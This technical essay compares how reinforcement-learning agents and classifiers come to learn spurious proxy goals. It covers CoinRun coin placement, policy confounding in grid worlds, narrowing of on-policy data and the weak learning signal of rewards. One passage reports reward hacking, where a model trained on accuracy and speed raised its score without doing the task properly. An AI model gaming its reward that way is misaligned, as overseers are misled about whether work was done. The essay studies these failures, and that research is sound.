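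The same value of α can also lead to different goals. Brown and Young's single-stage agents always saw the colour and shape of their object together, so "go to red things" and "go to crosses" earned the same reward in every training maze. When the trained agents chose between other pairs of objects, shape usually influenced them more than colour. The cross was the most influential feature and black the least. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite preference in an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a different maze. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. In both cases α was 0 for the two candidate goals, so the difference must have come from the objects, the networks or the details of training.

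This agrees with the first lesson from classifiers, that the minority fraction needed depends on how clear and simple the spurious feature is. But simplicity is harder to judge for an agent. jbkjr and Langosco suggest that agents in CoinRun learn to go right because it is a simple pattern of action, whereas the background of a bird picture is simple to detect. adamShimi predicted from their idea that correcting a proxy should take fewer examples when it is only slightly simpler than the intended goal. Going right seems much simpler than finding a coin, so CoinRun should need many examples, but 2% was enough. Either the prediction is wrong or the gap in simplicity is smaller than it looks.

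Langosco and colleagues also expect agents to prefer proxies that bring reward more often than the intended goal does. This preference has no obvious parallel in Waterbirds, where every picture has a label regardless of which feature the model uses.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a cue becomes a shortcut only for a tool that the model has learned to use well. When they put cues suggestive of code on the maths questions, instead of cues suggestive of search on the factual ones, hardly any shortcut formed, even though the imbalance between groups was identical. During training, the model had improved from about 45% to 75% correct on held-out factual questions but had made almost no progress in maths. They then put the code cues on the factual questions, where the model did use its tool well. This raised unnecessary searching by at most 3.5 points, compared with up to 39.2 for a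 matching cue. The group shares were the same in all these runs, so nobody could have predicted from the minority fraction which runs would produce a shortcut.

### Memorized exceptions and fresh levels

The theorem also doesn't show that the two learners fail in different ways. A wide network that has memorized its exceptions, as on CelebA, has zero training error, so it needs no slack. The learner in Theorem 1 does score lower on the rare cases, and training doesn't correct this.

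An agent that gets a newly generated level each time can fail only in the second way, because memorizing where one coin lay is useless if the level never appears again. As long as the agent ignores coins, it loses α · d of the available return on average, however long training lasts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated a new batch of levels for each round of training, and Brown and Young generated a new maze for each episode.

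In CoinRun, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps by default. If a well-played level takes 50 to 500 steps, that is 400,000 to 4 million episodes, or 4 to 40 plays of each level on average. If the coin's position was part of the fixed layout, the 2% of levels with random coins were about 2,000 levels that the agent played repeatedly.

Agents can overfit to thousands of levels. In OpenAI's *The generalization challenge*, agents trained on a fixed set of random mazes did noticeably worse on new ones, even when the set contained 20,000. Those agents had a memory component that the CoinRun agents lacked, but the finding shows that a large supply of levels doesn't automatically prevent memorization. The CoinRun agents could have learned 2,000 exceptions to "go right". Since they did much better on test levels, they must have learned something more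 general as well.

Two per cent may have been enough in CoinRun partly because it amounted to so many levels, more than eight times the number of minority pictures in Waterbirds. For classifiers, the number of minority examples matters as well as their share. In an environment with 1,000 levels, 2% would be only 20 disambiguating levels, and there would be little reason to expect the same result.

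However, agents trained on fresh levels can still learn the wrong goal. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, where memorization was impossible, disambiguating levels still had to make up about 1% to 10% of training, depending on the task. Of the four lessons, the second (memorization) therefore matters least for agents trained this way, and the fourth (delay) matters most. The closest supervised comparison is Qiu and colleagues' experiment with an endless supply of new examples, in which the network eventually learned the core feature even when the spurious feature matched it 99% of the time.

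If reinforcement learning agents obeyed the same rules as supervised networks, an agent trained on fresh levels should eventually learn the intended goal at any α above zero, and a larger α should only make it learn sooner. But Qiu and colleagues' network received a correct label for every minority example, however wrong its current rule was. An agent that runs past a coin gets no such correction, and its current behavior determines whether it ever discovers the reward it missed.

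## The view that an agent's own behaviour changes the comparison

Minority pictures make up 5% of Waterbirds throughout training, whereas an agent's data change as it learns because every update changes the policy that gathers them. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this difference. Some expect agents to be better protected than classifiers, because an agent can break correlations by trying things out, while a classifier can only observe them. Others have shown that an agent can create correlations that nobody put into its levels.

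### Acting as a way to break correlations

The hopeful argument rests on the difference between seeing that something happened and making it happen. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with sailors and scurvy. Sailors who happen to eat fruit may be healthy for some other reason. To learn what fruit does, a researcher would have to make every sailor eat it. Work on causality marks this kind of forced change with the do-operator:

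P(healthy | fruit) = share of healthy sailors among those who ate fruit

P(healthy | do(fruit)) = share of healthy sailors if all of them had to eat fruit

A classifier gets only observed data, while an agent picks its own actions and so gets data on their effects. Deng and colleagues conclude that on-policy learning can measure the total effect of an action directly, but that an agent that reuses data from other policies may pick up spurious correlations.

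Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, make the same point about agents that learn online, by acting in the environment as they train. Such an agent controls its actions, so it can intervene to remove spurious correlations. If this worked for every correlation, a small minority fraction would matter much less to an agent than to a classifier, because the agent could produce the missing cases itself.

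Ding and colleagues make a narrower claim, about correlations between an action and what follows it. They add that correlations between two parts of the agent's surroundings can survive even when the agent is free to intervene. Their example is a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. The car can brake and change lanes, but it can't make traffic heavy at night. CoinRun with the coin fixed at the right has the same problem, since the agent can't move the coin.

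Deng and colleagues also reject the idea that on-policy learning is immune. Suppose a recommendation system learns by showing items to users, and the items users click always have clickbait titles. The system learns correctly that recommending those items brings clicks, but it can't determine whether users wanted the content or fell for the title. Acting doesn't help it separate the two features, because they occur together in every item it can show. It may then learn a policy based on clickbait, which fails when the titles change. Clickbait in this example corresponds to the water background in Waterbirds.

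To measure the damage, Ding and colleagues built eight driving and robot-arm tasks that each had a spurious correlation in training but not in testing. They reported scores relative to the training performance of a standard agent, trained online with a method called soft actor-critic, so that agent's training score is 1.00 on every task. Its test scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.81. Their own method scored between 0.61 and 1.04 on the same tests. It took a share of the agent's stored experiences, replaced one feature in each with the value from another experience, and used a learned model to predict what would have followed. Altering 20% to 70% of the data worked well, but altering 1% gave no protection. The altered experiences resemble minority examples, but many of the swaps may leave the harmful correlation intact, so the percentages aren't comparable with α.

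A smaller experiment shows why acting was not enough. In *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025), the agent observes two numbers, only one of which affects the reward. The other changes along with it, and the agent cannot control it separately. A soft actor-critic agent came to rely on both. To learn which one mattered, it would have had to change one number while holding the other fixed, and no action did that. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a more recent survey, likewise warns that standard agents exploit any feature that correlates with reward, whether or not it causes the reward.

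Acting therefore breaks a correlation only where the agent's actions can make one feature occur without the other. Elsewhere, the designer has to break it. Ding and colleagues compare domain randomization to a randomized controlled trial, because the designer sets features at random instead of leaving them to occur together. Randomly placing the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels is an intervention of this kind by the designer.

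### How an agent comes to ignore a signal

In some environments the agent can reach situations where the features disagree, and early in training it does so by accident. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows what can happen once it stops. Its main example, the Frozen T-Maze, is a small grid with the start on the left and two goals on the right, a green one at the top and a purple one at the bottom. The agent always observes its location, but it sees a green or purple signal only in the starting cell. Reaching the goal of that colour gives a reward of +1, reaching the other goal gives −1, and every step gives −0.1. The agent's network receives a stack of past observations, so it can learn to remember the signal if doing so increases its reward.

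An agent that wanders at random may end up on the upper path after either signal, so it needs the signal to identify the rewarded goal. Once it has learned the shortest routes, it goes up after green and down after purple. From then on, being on the upper path means that the signal was green. After its first move, the agent can ignore the signal and choose a goal by location alone without losing reward, as long as it keeps to its two routes.

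Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. A confounder is a common cause that makes two things go together, and here the policy ties the agent's location to the signal. The do-operator shows what is wrong with the resulting rule:

reward at the green goal, when the trained policy leads there = +1

reward at the green goal, given do(location = green goal) = +1 or −1, depending on the signal

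The first line covers only the situations that the policy visits. The second covers every situation with the same location, including those in which the signal was purple and something else brought the agent there. In general, let Φ(s) be the part of a situation s that the network uses, such as location alone. A policy π confounds this representation if, for some situation and some action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

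where R is the reward, or if the probabilities of what happens next differ in the same way. Suau and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a policy lets an agent manage with only some of the variables that the whole task requires.

To test whether agents form such habits, the researchers trained PPO agents in the plain maze and then put ice in the middle of it. The ice pushes an agent from the upper path to the lower one, or the other way round. An agent that remembered the signal would walk back. The trained agents could no longer choose the correct goal, and their returns fell. The ice only forced them onto routes that were also possible in the original maze, so the test contained no unfamiliar places.

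A rough calculation shows how this differs from a fixed minority fraction. Suppose the two signals are equally common, and the agent takes the matching path with probability p and stays on it. Visits to the upper path after a purple signal are the minority examples, because they contradict the rule "up here, green pays". Their share of all visits to the upper path is

m = 1 − p

A random agent has p = 0.5, so half of its visits are minority examples. At p = 0.95 the share is 5%, as in Waterbirds, and at p = 1 it is zero. The share falls because the agent gets better at its task, while the maze and the signals stay the same.

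So both conclusions about acting hold in this maze, but at different times. Early on, the agent generates more counterexamples than most datasets contain. Later it generates none, and the network can lose what it learned from them. Suau and colleagues observed this loss by switching the remembered signal from green to purple and measuring how much the policy's choices changed. Before training, the switch had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect in the top right of the maze, where the agent has to choose a goal. That effect then weakened and was gone by 100,000 steps.

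In the T-Maze, the agent first learned to use the right feature and then dropped it, so more training did harm. Qiu and colleagues found the opposite order in classifiers, which learned the spurious feature first and the core feature later, so more training helped. The T-Maze result also doesn't fit the pattern Brown and Young found, in which what an agent had learned to value early on survived later training.

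Policy confounding is a fault in the information an agent acts on, and it need not give the agent a different goal. In the T-Maze, however, policy confounding is hard to tell apart from a different goal, because an agent that walks efficiently to whichever goal is on its side of the maze behaves much like one pursuing a proxy goal.

### Old experience and random actions

If narrow data cause the problem, broader data should reduce it. Suau and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds, averaging over 10 random seeds. They used the T-Maze, Key2Door, in which the agent must fetch a key at one end of a corridor before opening a door at the other, and Diversion, in which a sign in the test version forces the agent off its usual row. In Diversion the agent can see everything it needs at every step, so the problem isn't limited to tasks that require memory.

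The experiments compared PPO with DQN, an off-policy method that stores experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. In all three worlds, PPO's return in the test version rose and then fell as the agent settled on a route. DQN kept performing as well as possible in both the training and test versions long after it had found the best policy. This comparison alone doesn't prove that replaying old data made the difference, because DQN also differs from PPO in that it estimates the value of each action and has no separate policy network.

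Comparing DQN agents with different buffer sizes gives better evidence. Agents with a buffer of 100,000 experiences handled the ice, but those that kept only the latest 10,000 had declining returns in the icy maze, because the smaller buffer lost its exploratory experiences sooner. DQN's share of random actions fell from 100% to zero over the first 20,000 steps, so a buffer of 10,000 has lost all of that exploration by step 30,000, while a buffer of 100,000 keeps some of it until step 120,000. In a much longer run, the large buffer would also fill up with routine trips, so a buffer of any fixed size may only postpone the problem.

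Continued exploration also worked. When 10% of DQN's actions stayed random to the end, the small buffer was enough. PPO's performance on the ice no longer declined when its chosen actions were replaced with random ones 20% of the time. The same change helped in Diversion but not in Key2Door.

Figures in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) suggest why Key2Door was harder. They come from a version of the corridor with cells numbered 0 to 6, in which the agent starts in cell 2 and can move only left or right. Moving right from cell 6 opens the door, which scores 1 point if the agent has the key and 0 otherwise. The habit to avoid is moving right from cell 6 regardless of the key. The table shows how often an agent in cell 6 lacks the key, depending on how reliably it takes the best action. The last two columns give the advantage of moving right, calculated with a critic that receives only the location.

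| Probability of the best action | Visits to cell 6 without the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (random) | 16.8% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.6 | 6.9% | 0.118 | −0.882 |
| 0.7 | 1.8% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.8 | 0.3% | 0.015 | −0.985 |
| 0.9 | under 0.1% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

A perfect agent with 20% of its actions replaced by random ones still takes the better of two actions 90% of the time, because half of the random choices are also right. According to the last row, such an agent would almost never reach cell 6 without the key. Even a completely random agent usually has the key by the time it gets there, so noise could never raise the minority share above about 17%. In the T-Maze, however, a random agent sees both combinations equally often. The same amount of noise can therefore give very different minority shares in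 two environments. Suau and colleagues also note that too much noise changes which policy is best, so a designer can't just keep adding it.

### How the advantage partly counteracts the habit

The 2025 paper has a further argument, about how PPO and similar methods weight the actions they learn from. They could weight each action by its expected return, Q, and make actions with high returns likelier. In practice they usually reduce noise by weighting it by its advantage, Q minus the critic's prediction. Suau argues that this also weakens policy confounding, and proves that the advantage can be written as

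advantage = (1 − P) · (Q − Q̃)

The formula compares combinations of situation and action that look alike to the critic. P is how often the combination in question occurs among them, so the factor 1 − P shrinks as that combination becomes more common. Q̃ is the average expected return of the others, weighted by how often each occurs.

For the random agent in the table's first row, P for "has the key, moves right" is 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416. The expected return for this combination is 1, and the average for the other combinations is about 0.477, so the advantage is (1 − 0.416) × (1 − 0.477) ≈ 0.305.

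With Q as the weight, moving right gets a weight of 1 with the key and 0 without it, under every policy. Every occurrence of the common case therefore trains the network at full strength to move right in cell 6, and the rare case does nothing to counteract this. With the advantage as the weight instead, the rare mistake gets a large negative weight and the common success gets a small positive one.

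The table suggests that advantages mainly reduce the weight on the common success, although this looks like upweighting a minority group. From the first row to the last, the weight on the common success shrinks about fiftyfold. The weight on the rare mistake grows by a factor of only 1.4, which cannot make up for visits without the key becoming more than a hundred times rarer. Late in training, advantages therefore probably serve more to stop routine successes from overwriting what the agent learned earlier than to teach it about the key.

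Suau trained agents with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler on-policy method, in the same three grid worlds, again with 10 seeds. Agents trained on Q did badly in the test versions, and agents trained on advantages did well. After 100,000 steps in the T-Maze, the agents trained on Q ignored the signal everywhere except at the start and always took the same path for each colour. The agents trained on advantages used the signal throughout the maze and kept varying their routes.

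But PPO failed in the 2023 experiments even though it normally uses advantages. Suau suggests this happened because most PPO programs normalize the advantages in each batch before the update, which cancels the effect of the factor 1 − P. In a batch of routine successes, the advantages are tiny, and normalization makes them large again. In Key2Door, agents failed the test when trained with normalization and passed when trained without it. This one implementation detail could therefore lead two agents trained on identical levels, with the same α, to rely on different features.

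The choice of weight matters only because training estimates the update from samples. Subtracting the critic's prediction leaves the exact average update unchanged, but a batch may contain only visits with the key, and the update then depends only on those visits. Larger batches should therefore help agents trained on Q, and they did in Key2Door and Diversion, but they hardly helped in the T-Maze.

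Suau and colleagues had designed all three worlds to provoke policy confounding, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex environments. The theorem also assumes that the expected return comes at least partly from complete playthroughs. The result no longer holds in this form if the estimate of Q also comes from a network that ignores the key. For these reasons, Suau claims only that advantages can reduce policy confounding, not that they guarantee a policy based on real causes.

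### Correlations that no level contains

Suau and colleagues distinguish their examples from those of Langosco and colleagues, who deliberately built a correlation into the training levels. One test of the difference is whether the correlation would remain if the agent acted at random. It would remain in CoinRun with a fixed coin, because the coin is at the right-hand end whatever the agent does, but it would vanish in the T-Maze. Key2Door is an intermediate case. Because of where the agent starts, even a random agent is likely to have the key by the time it reaches cell 6, and an agent with a skilled policy is almost certain to have it.

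The distinction also explains an apparent disagreement about off-policy learning, which Deng and colleagues describe as a source of spurious correlations and Suau and colleagues recommend as a remedy. DQN's buffer held the agent's own earlier attempts, including routes it had since abandoned. These help against a correlation that the current policy has created, but not against one that was there from the start. Soft actor-critic also trains on stored experience, and it still failed the tests of Ding and colleagues, presumably because none of its past driving included heavy traffic at night.

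Data from another agent's policy can even add a misleading correlation. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a learner that studies an expert's play in an Atari game. The expert could see the opponent, but the learner sees only its near surroundings. Shots to the centre look more effective to the learner than they are, presumably because the expert played them when the opponent was badly placed. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) notes more generally that an old policy's experiences may not reflect the situations the new policy will meet.

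The disambiguating share describes only the correlations built into the levels. The T-Maze has a single layout and an unbiased signal, so a designer who inspected it before training would find nothing to correct. Suau and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which a robot fetches coffee and makes copies. The direct corridor to the coffee machine is shorter than the way through the printer room, so the robot enters the printer room only when it needs copies. One day the corridor is blocked, and the robot is sent for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a copy of a paper. The robot would have formed this habit even if requests for coffee and copies had been equally common in training.

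In these cases one can measure a minority share during training, as with m = 1 − p, but that share is a result of training. It varies across the maze and falls as the agent improves. The supervised findings come from experiments where researchers fixed the minority fraction, so they don't cover a learner whose own progress makes counterexamples rarer.

Video games offer many opportunities for such habits. Suau and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents used the game timer or background clouds as cues for what to do next. Once the agent's policy has settled, both show how far it has got. Moving a coin in some levels wouldn't necessarily remove such cues.

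A designer can still change some of these problems so that α applies. In Key2Door, some training episodes could start in cell 6 without the key, where the habit of moving right earns no reward. The share of such episodes would be a disambiguating share in the ordinary sense and would not change with the policy. But the designer would have to guess the habit before the agent formed it, and neither of Suau's papers measures how many such episodes would be enough.

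### How far on-policy data narrow in practice

Suau and colleagues leave open how often policy confounding occurs outside simple grid worlds. Work from 2025 and 2026 provides indirect evidence by showing how much an agent's data can narrow during training.

The closest case comes from drone racing. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that PPO policies trained on one racetrack had in effect memorized a single flight path. Adding a gate on the path the drone already flew made it crash, even though it didn't need to change course. On unseen tracks, these policies succeeded 0.0% of the time, while a policy trained on many tracks at once succeeded 69.8% of the time. On four human-designed tracks that it hadn't seen, the many-track policy was only about 15% slower than specialists trained for each one.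 Its training replaced a track with a new one once the drone's returns there stopped changing, before the drone could overfit. But the researchers chose to train the specialists on a single track, so the experiment can't show how much of the failure came from that choice and how much from the policies' own narrowing.

Language models show the narrowing more clearly. Developers often train them on problems whose answers a program can check, rewarding each correct attempt. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reproduces the process with a small artificial policy that has three correct outputs. An output with probability 0.6 appears about six times in ten samples, while one with probability 0.1 appears about once. The more common output is therefore rewarded more often, and its probability grows until it is nearly 1, even though the other two are equally correct. *Differential Smoothing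 Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly proves, in a simplified setting, that the more likely a correct attempt was before training, the more probability it gains.

This can continue even after the model has learned to solve a problem. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), further updates on such a problem mostly concentrate probability on the attempts the model already favours. Accuracy on a single try improves, but the chance that at least one of many tries succeeds falls. *BODHI* (2026) found that this kind of training made models' continuations less varied in meaning than training on another model's answers did, and that exploration collapsed in the same way in mazes.

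Researchers knew of the problem long before language models. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists the classic remedies, rewarding randomness or restricting how far the policy can move, and notes that they can make training unstable or limit the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that settle on a few of many equally rewarding courses of action. The T-Maze habit begins the same way. The maze has several shortest routes to each goal, and the agent can ignore the signal only if the routes it settles on for the two colours don't overlap.

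The language-model studies measure a loss of variety, but none shows that a model came to rely on a spurious feature. Policy confounding requires a loss of variety, but such a loss may also be harmless. For example, a model that always solves an equation in the same way may still base its answer on the equation.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that the loss of variety spreads from problems a model has solved to problems it hasn't, and that variety ends up even lower on the unsolved ones. If CoinRun agents behaved the same way, an agent that had settled on running right in the 98% of levels where this works would also explore less in the other 2%, the disambiguating levels. It would then find the coin by chance less often there, even though α had stayed the same.

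## How much one disambiguating episode teaches compared with one labelled example

One disambiguating episode may teach less than one labelled minority picture, even when both kinds of example make up the same share of the data, because a reward scores only what the agent tried. How much less depends mainly on how often the agent already does the right thing.

### The same decision with a label and with a reward

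Suppose a network has to choose between two options, such as going for the coin and running past it. It computes a number z, known as a logit, and picks the right option with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training should push z upwards. With a label, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, and the size of the push is

label: d(log p)/dz = 1 − p

With a reward of 1 for the right option and 0 for the wrong one, the expected reward is p itself. Reinforcement learning increases p directly, and the push is

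reward: dp/dz = p(1 − p)

On average, the reward's push on z is p times the label's. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, an agent that picks the right option gets the same push as it would from a label, 1 − p. The agent picks the right option in a fraction p of episodes. In the rest, the reward is zero and z doesn't move, whereas a label would have moved it every time.

A disambiguating share α therefore acts at first like a smaller labelled share:

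effective share ≈ α · p

If α is 2% and the agent takes the right option 5% of the time, the effective share is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%. A larger step size can't make up for this, because it would also speed up learning on the ordinary levels. An agent that pursues the proxy already succeeds on those levels nearly every time, so p is close to 1 and the agent learns almost as much from a reward as it would from a label.

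The same factor appears in real networks. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, trained some networks to recognize handwritten digits by showing them the correct digit, and others by telling them only whether their guess was right. For each image, the reward gradient is the label gradient multiplied by the network's current probability of guessing correctly. Letting the network guess many times per image reduced the noise, but the error stopped falling at the level set by the exact reward gradient, so the average update is a problem as well as the noise. Osband's method, which gives more weight to rare successes, got below that level and closed about half the gap to training with labels.

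The gap can be much larger when p starts very low. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs for which an untrained network picks the right class about once in a thousand guesses. Training on labels produced steady gains, but REINFORCE made no meaningful progress, even with a very large number of guesses per photograph.

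### When training rescales the reward

The factor p holds for one decision with a reward of 0 or 1 and no rescaling of advantages. CoinRun involves hundreds of decisions, which adds the problem of dividing credit among them. Rescaling is easier to handle because its effect on a single decision has a simple formula.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, has the model attempt each task several times. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes MaxRL, which divides the same difference by the group's average reward instead. The table shows the average push on z for three values of p, calculated from that paper's formulas.

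| Feedback | Push on z | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 − p | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Reward, not rescaled | p(1 − p) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Reward, GRPO | √(p(1 − p)) | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Reward, MaxRL with 8 attempts | (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)⁸) | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

With labels, the push on a level that the agent gets right 5% of the time is 19 times as strong as on one it gets right 95% of the time. With unscaled rewards, the push is the same on both levels. GRPO makes it more than four times stronger on both, so it speeds up learning without shifting the balance towards the disambiguating levels. The normalization in most PPO programs doesn't shift the balance within a batch either, since it divides every advantage by the same number.

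MaxRL brings reinforcement learning closer to label training. *RL2ML* (2026) describes ordinary reinforcement learning as giving each task a weight of 1, and maximum likelihood, the objective behind label training, as giving it a weight of 1/p. The 1/p weight exactly cancels the factor of p that weakens ordinary reinforcement learning's push. MaxRL's weight approaches 1/p as the number of attempts grows, but at p = 0.05 eight attempts recover only about a third of the label's push.

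### Counting bits

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* argues that supervised learning on text provides information in proportion to the number of tokens (pieces of words) in an episode, while a policy-gradient method gets roughly one bit per episode, however long the episode is. When episodes have thousands of tokens, the policy-gradient method gets about 1,000 times less information per token than supervised learning does.

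The company tested a consequence of this argument by training a model on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that supplies about 320,000 bits. If that is all there is to learn, a small add-on to the network (a LoRA adapter) should be able to store it. The smallest adapter, with about 3 million parameters, learned as well as the full network did.

Later work gives similar ratios. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) reports that a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, compared with about 17,600 bits for full targets on a 1,024-token answer. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that producing the attempts takes much more compute than reading existing text.

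These ratios would greatly exaggerate the difference between CoinRun and Waterbirds. They compare a reward with a full written answer, but a Waterbirds label, like the reward, has only two possible values. A thousandfold gap would arise only if the reward were compared with a complete demonstration of how to play the level.

The essay *bits per sample* offers a closer comparison. It puts the information in a label at −log p and the information in a pass-or-fail reward at no more than the entropy of the result. For p = 0.05, measured in bits:

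label: −log₂ 0.05 ≈ 4.3 bits

reward: −0.05 · log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 · log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

By this count, a reward is worth about a fifteenth of a label, close to the twentieth calculated from the gradients. But the entropy measures how much an observer learns from a result if they already know that the agent succeeds 5% of the time. If there are only two options, an ideal learner could identify the right one from a failure by elimination, and so learn as much as from a label. REINFORCE does not use that inference. In CoinRun, elimination would help little, because a failed run rules out only one of a vast number of routes through the level.

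A reward that carries only a few bits of information may still be useful. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 parameters of a language model on school maths problems. Training with rewards raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while training on worked solutions raised it to 83%. They hypothesise that a worked solution contains many irrelevant details that the model can't tell apart from the important ones. With rewards, features unrelated to success average out over many attempts. A proxy goal such as going right wouldn't average out, because going right coincides with reward in 98% of the training levels.

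### Episodes that teach nothing useful

If an agent never goes for the coin, p is zero and so is the average push, although a label would push hardest in this case. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies how much reward feedback a model needs to learn answers of a given length. In the paper's simplified model, the number of scored attempts needed grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the starting policy's chance of producing the right answer. If that policy is hardly better than guessing, p shrinks exponentially with answer length, and the number of attempts may grow exponentially. In the paper's experiment, when only the final answer earned a reward, the chance of success stayed near zero on the tasks where it started there.

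The training program can also overlook a level because the agent has not yet succeeded on it. In one of the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the agent earns rewards by opening chests with keys, and the proxy goal is to collect keys. Some of their methods choose levels where the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible return. One version estimated the best possible return from the highest return the agent had achieved on that level. The disambiguating levels had few chests, so the agent seldom got a high return there by chance, and the estimate missed much of the shortfall. The more flexible of the two methods that relied on this estimate did worse than drawing levels at random.

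An accidental success can be worse than none, because it rewards the agent for going right. If going right collects the coin with probability q, the average push falls to p(1 − p)(1 − q) and the effective share to

α · p · (1 − q)

With the 59% accidental collection that Armstrong and colleagues measured, an effective share of 0.1% becomes 0.04%.

The critic can also make failures uninformative. Let b be the critic's prediction. The push from a single episode is then

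success: (1 − b)(1 − p)

failure: b · p

Suppose p is 0.05 and the critic, trained mostly on ordinary levels, still predicts 0.95 on a disambiguating level. A success and a failure then both push z up by 0.0475. Once the critic has learned that the agent usually fails on disambiguating levels and predicts 0.05, a success pushes z up by 0.90 and a failure by only 0.0025. The average push is 0.0475 with either prediction, but with the second, 95% of it comes from the rare successes. An agent that plays 20 disambiguating episodes has a 36% chance of never succeeding, and it would then learn almost nothing from them.

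The CoinRun critic started out closer to the first situation. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic of an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. Its predictions were much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and across 950 images a visible coin made no discernible difference. Such a critic would predict a reward at the wall even with no coin there, so failed episodes would teach the agent something until the critic stopped making that prediction.

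But correcting the critic might not correct the policy, because the two had learned different proxies. Langosco and colleagues also built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The critic's predictions peaked just in front of the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

### When every attempt in a group fails

GRPO has no critic, so it can learn from a task only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If all of them get the same reward, every advantage is zero. For a group of 8 attempts at p = 0.05, the chance of a mixed result is

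1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸ = 1 − 0.05⁸ − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

The model therefore learns nothing from about two thirds of the groups on such tasks. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that must decide whether to intervene, points out that learning would be most valuable on exactly the tasks where every attempt makes the same mistake.

A second reward can misdirect training when the first gives no signal. The model in *LightningRL* (2026) earned rewards for both accuracy and speed. When every attempt in a group was wrong, speed alone determined the update, and this often led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task properly. Giving a CoinRun agent a small bonus for moving right would risk something similar, because only the bonus would train the agent on levels where it never got the coin.

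One remedy is to discard groups with identical results. The training system *DAPO* (2025) keeps drawing tasks, dropping those that the model always solves or always fails, until the batch is full. Adding this filter raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of the system's changes.

*DAPO* measured accuracy in maths, not what goal a model had learned, but the same filter would also change the disambiguating share. Suppose the agent succeeds 99% of the time on ordinary levels and 5% of the time on disambiguating ones, and plays each level 8 times. About 7.7% of the ordinary groups have mixed results, compared with 34% of the disambiguating ones. If α is 2%, the share of disambiguating groups that remain is

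0.02 × 0.34 / (0.02 × 0.34 + 0.98 × 0.077) ≈ 8%

In this case, the filter quadruples the share, mostly by removing levels the agent has already mastered. If p were 0.1% instead of 5%, fewer than 1% of the disambiguating groups would survive and the share would drop to about 0.2%. The same filter can therefore help an agent that sometimes goes for the coin but hinder one that almost never does.

It also costs computing time. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many attempts at one task it takes, on average, to get both a success and a failure:

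expected attempts = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

This is about 20 at p = 0.05 and about 100 at p = 0.01. The benefit isn't certain either. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), which used groups of 8, accuracy peaked after about 75 steps, and the filter then held back further improvement.

### How the gap closes

So far we have held p fixed, but each success makes the next more likely. As p rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the reward's push grows about fivefold, from 0.0475 to 0.25, while the label's push falls from 0.95 to 0.5. Learning from rewards therefore takes fewer episodes in total than you would estimate from the first push alone.

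A rough calculation gives the size of the difference. It follows the average update until p reaches 50%, ignoring noise and treating the decision as separate from everything else the network learns. The units depend on the step size, so only the ratio matters.

| Starting p | Training needed with labels | Training needed with rewards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 3.9 | 25 | 6 |
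| 0.01 | 5.6 | 108 | 19 |
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 1,013 | 128 |

An agent that starts at 5% needs about 6 times as many episodes as a classifier needs labels, not 20 times as many. Going from 50% to 95% takes only about 19% more training with rewards than with labels. From a low starting value p, the training needed with rewards grows roughly as 1/p, which agrees with Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's result. Raising p from 0.1% to 5% would reduce the training needed far more than doubling α would.

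Developers can raise the success rate in several ways. A demonstration shows the right action directly, so it works like a label. In the MaxRL maze experiments, the network first had a short period of supervised training so that it would sometimes solve a maze from the start of reinforcement learning. *bits per sample* recommends curricula whose tasks get harder as the model improves. It also suggests that self-play has worked well in games because an opponent of similar strength keeps the success rate near 50%, where a pass-or-fail result carries the most information.

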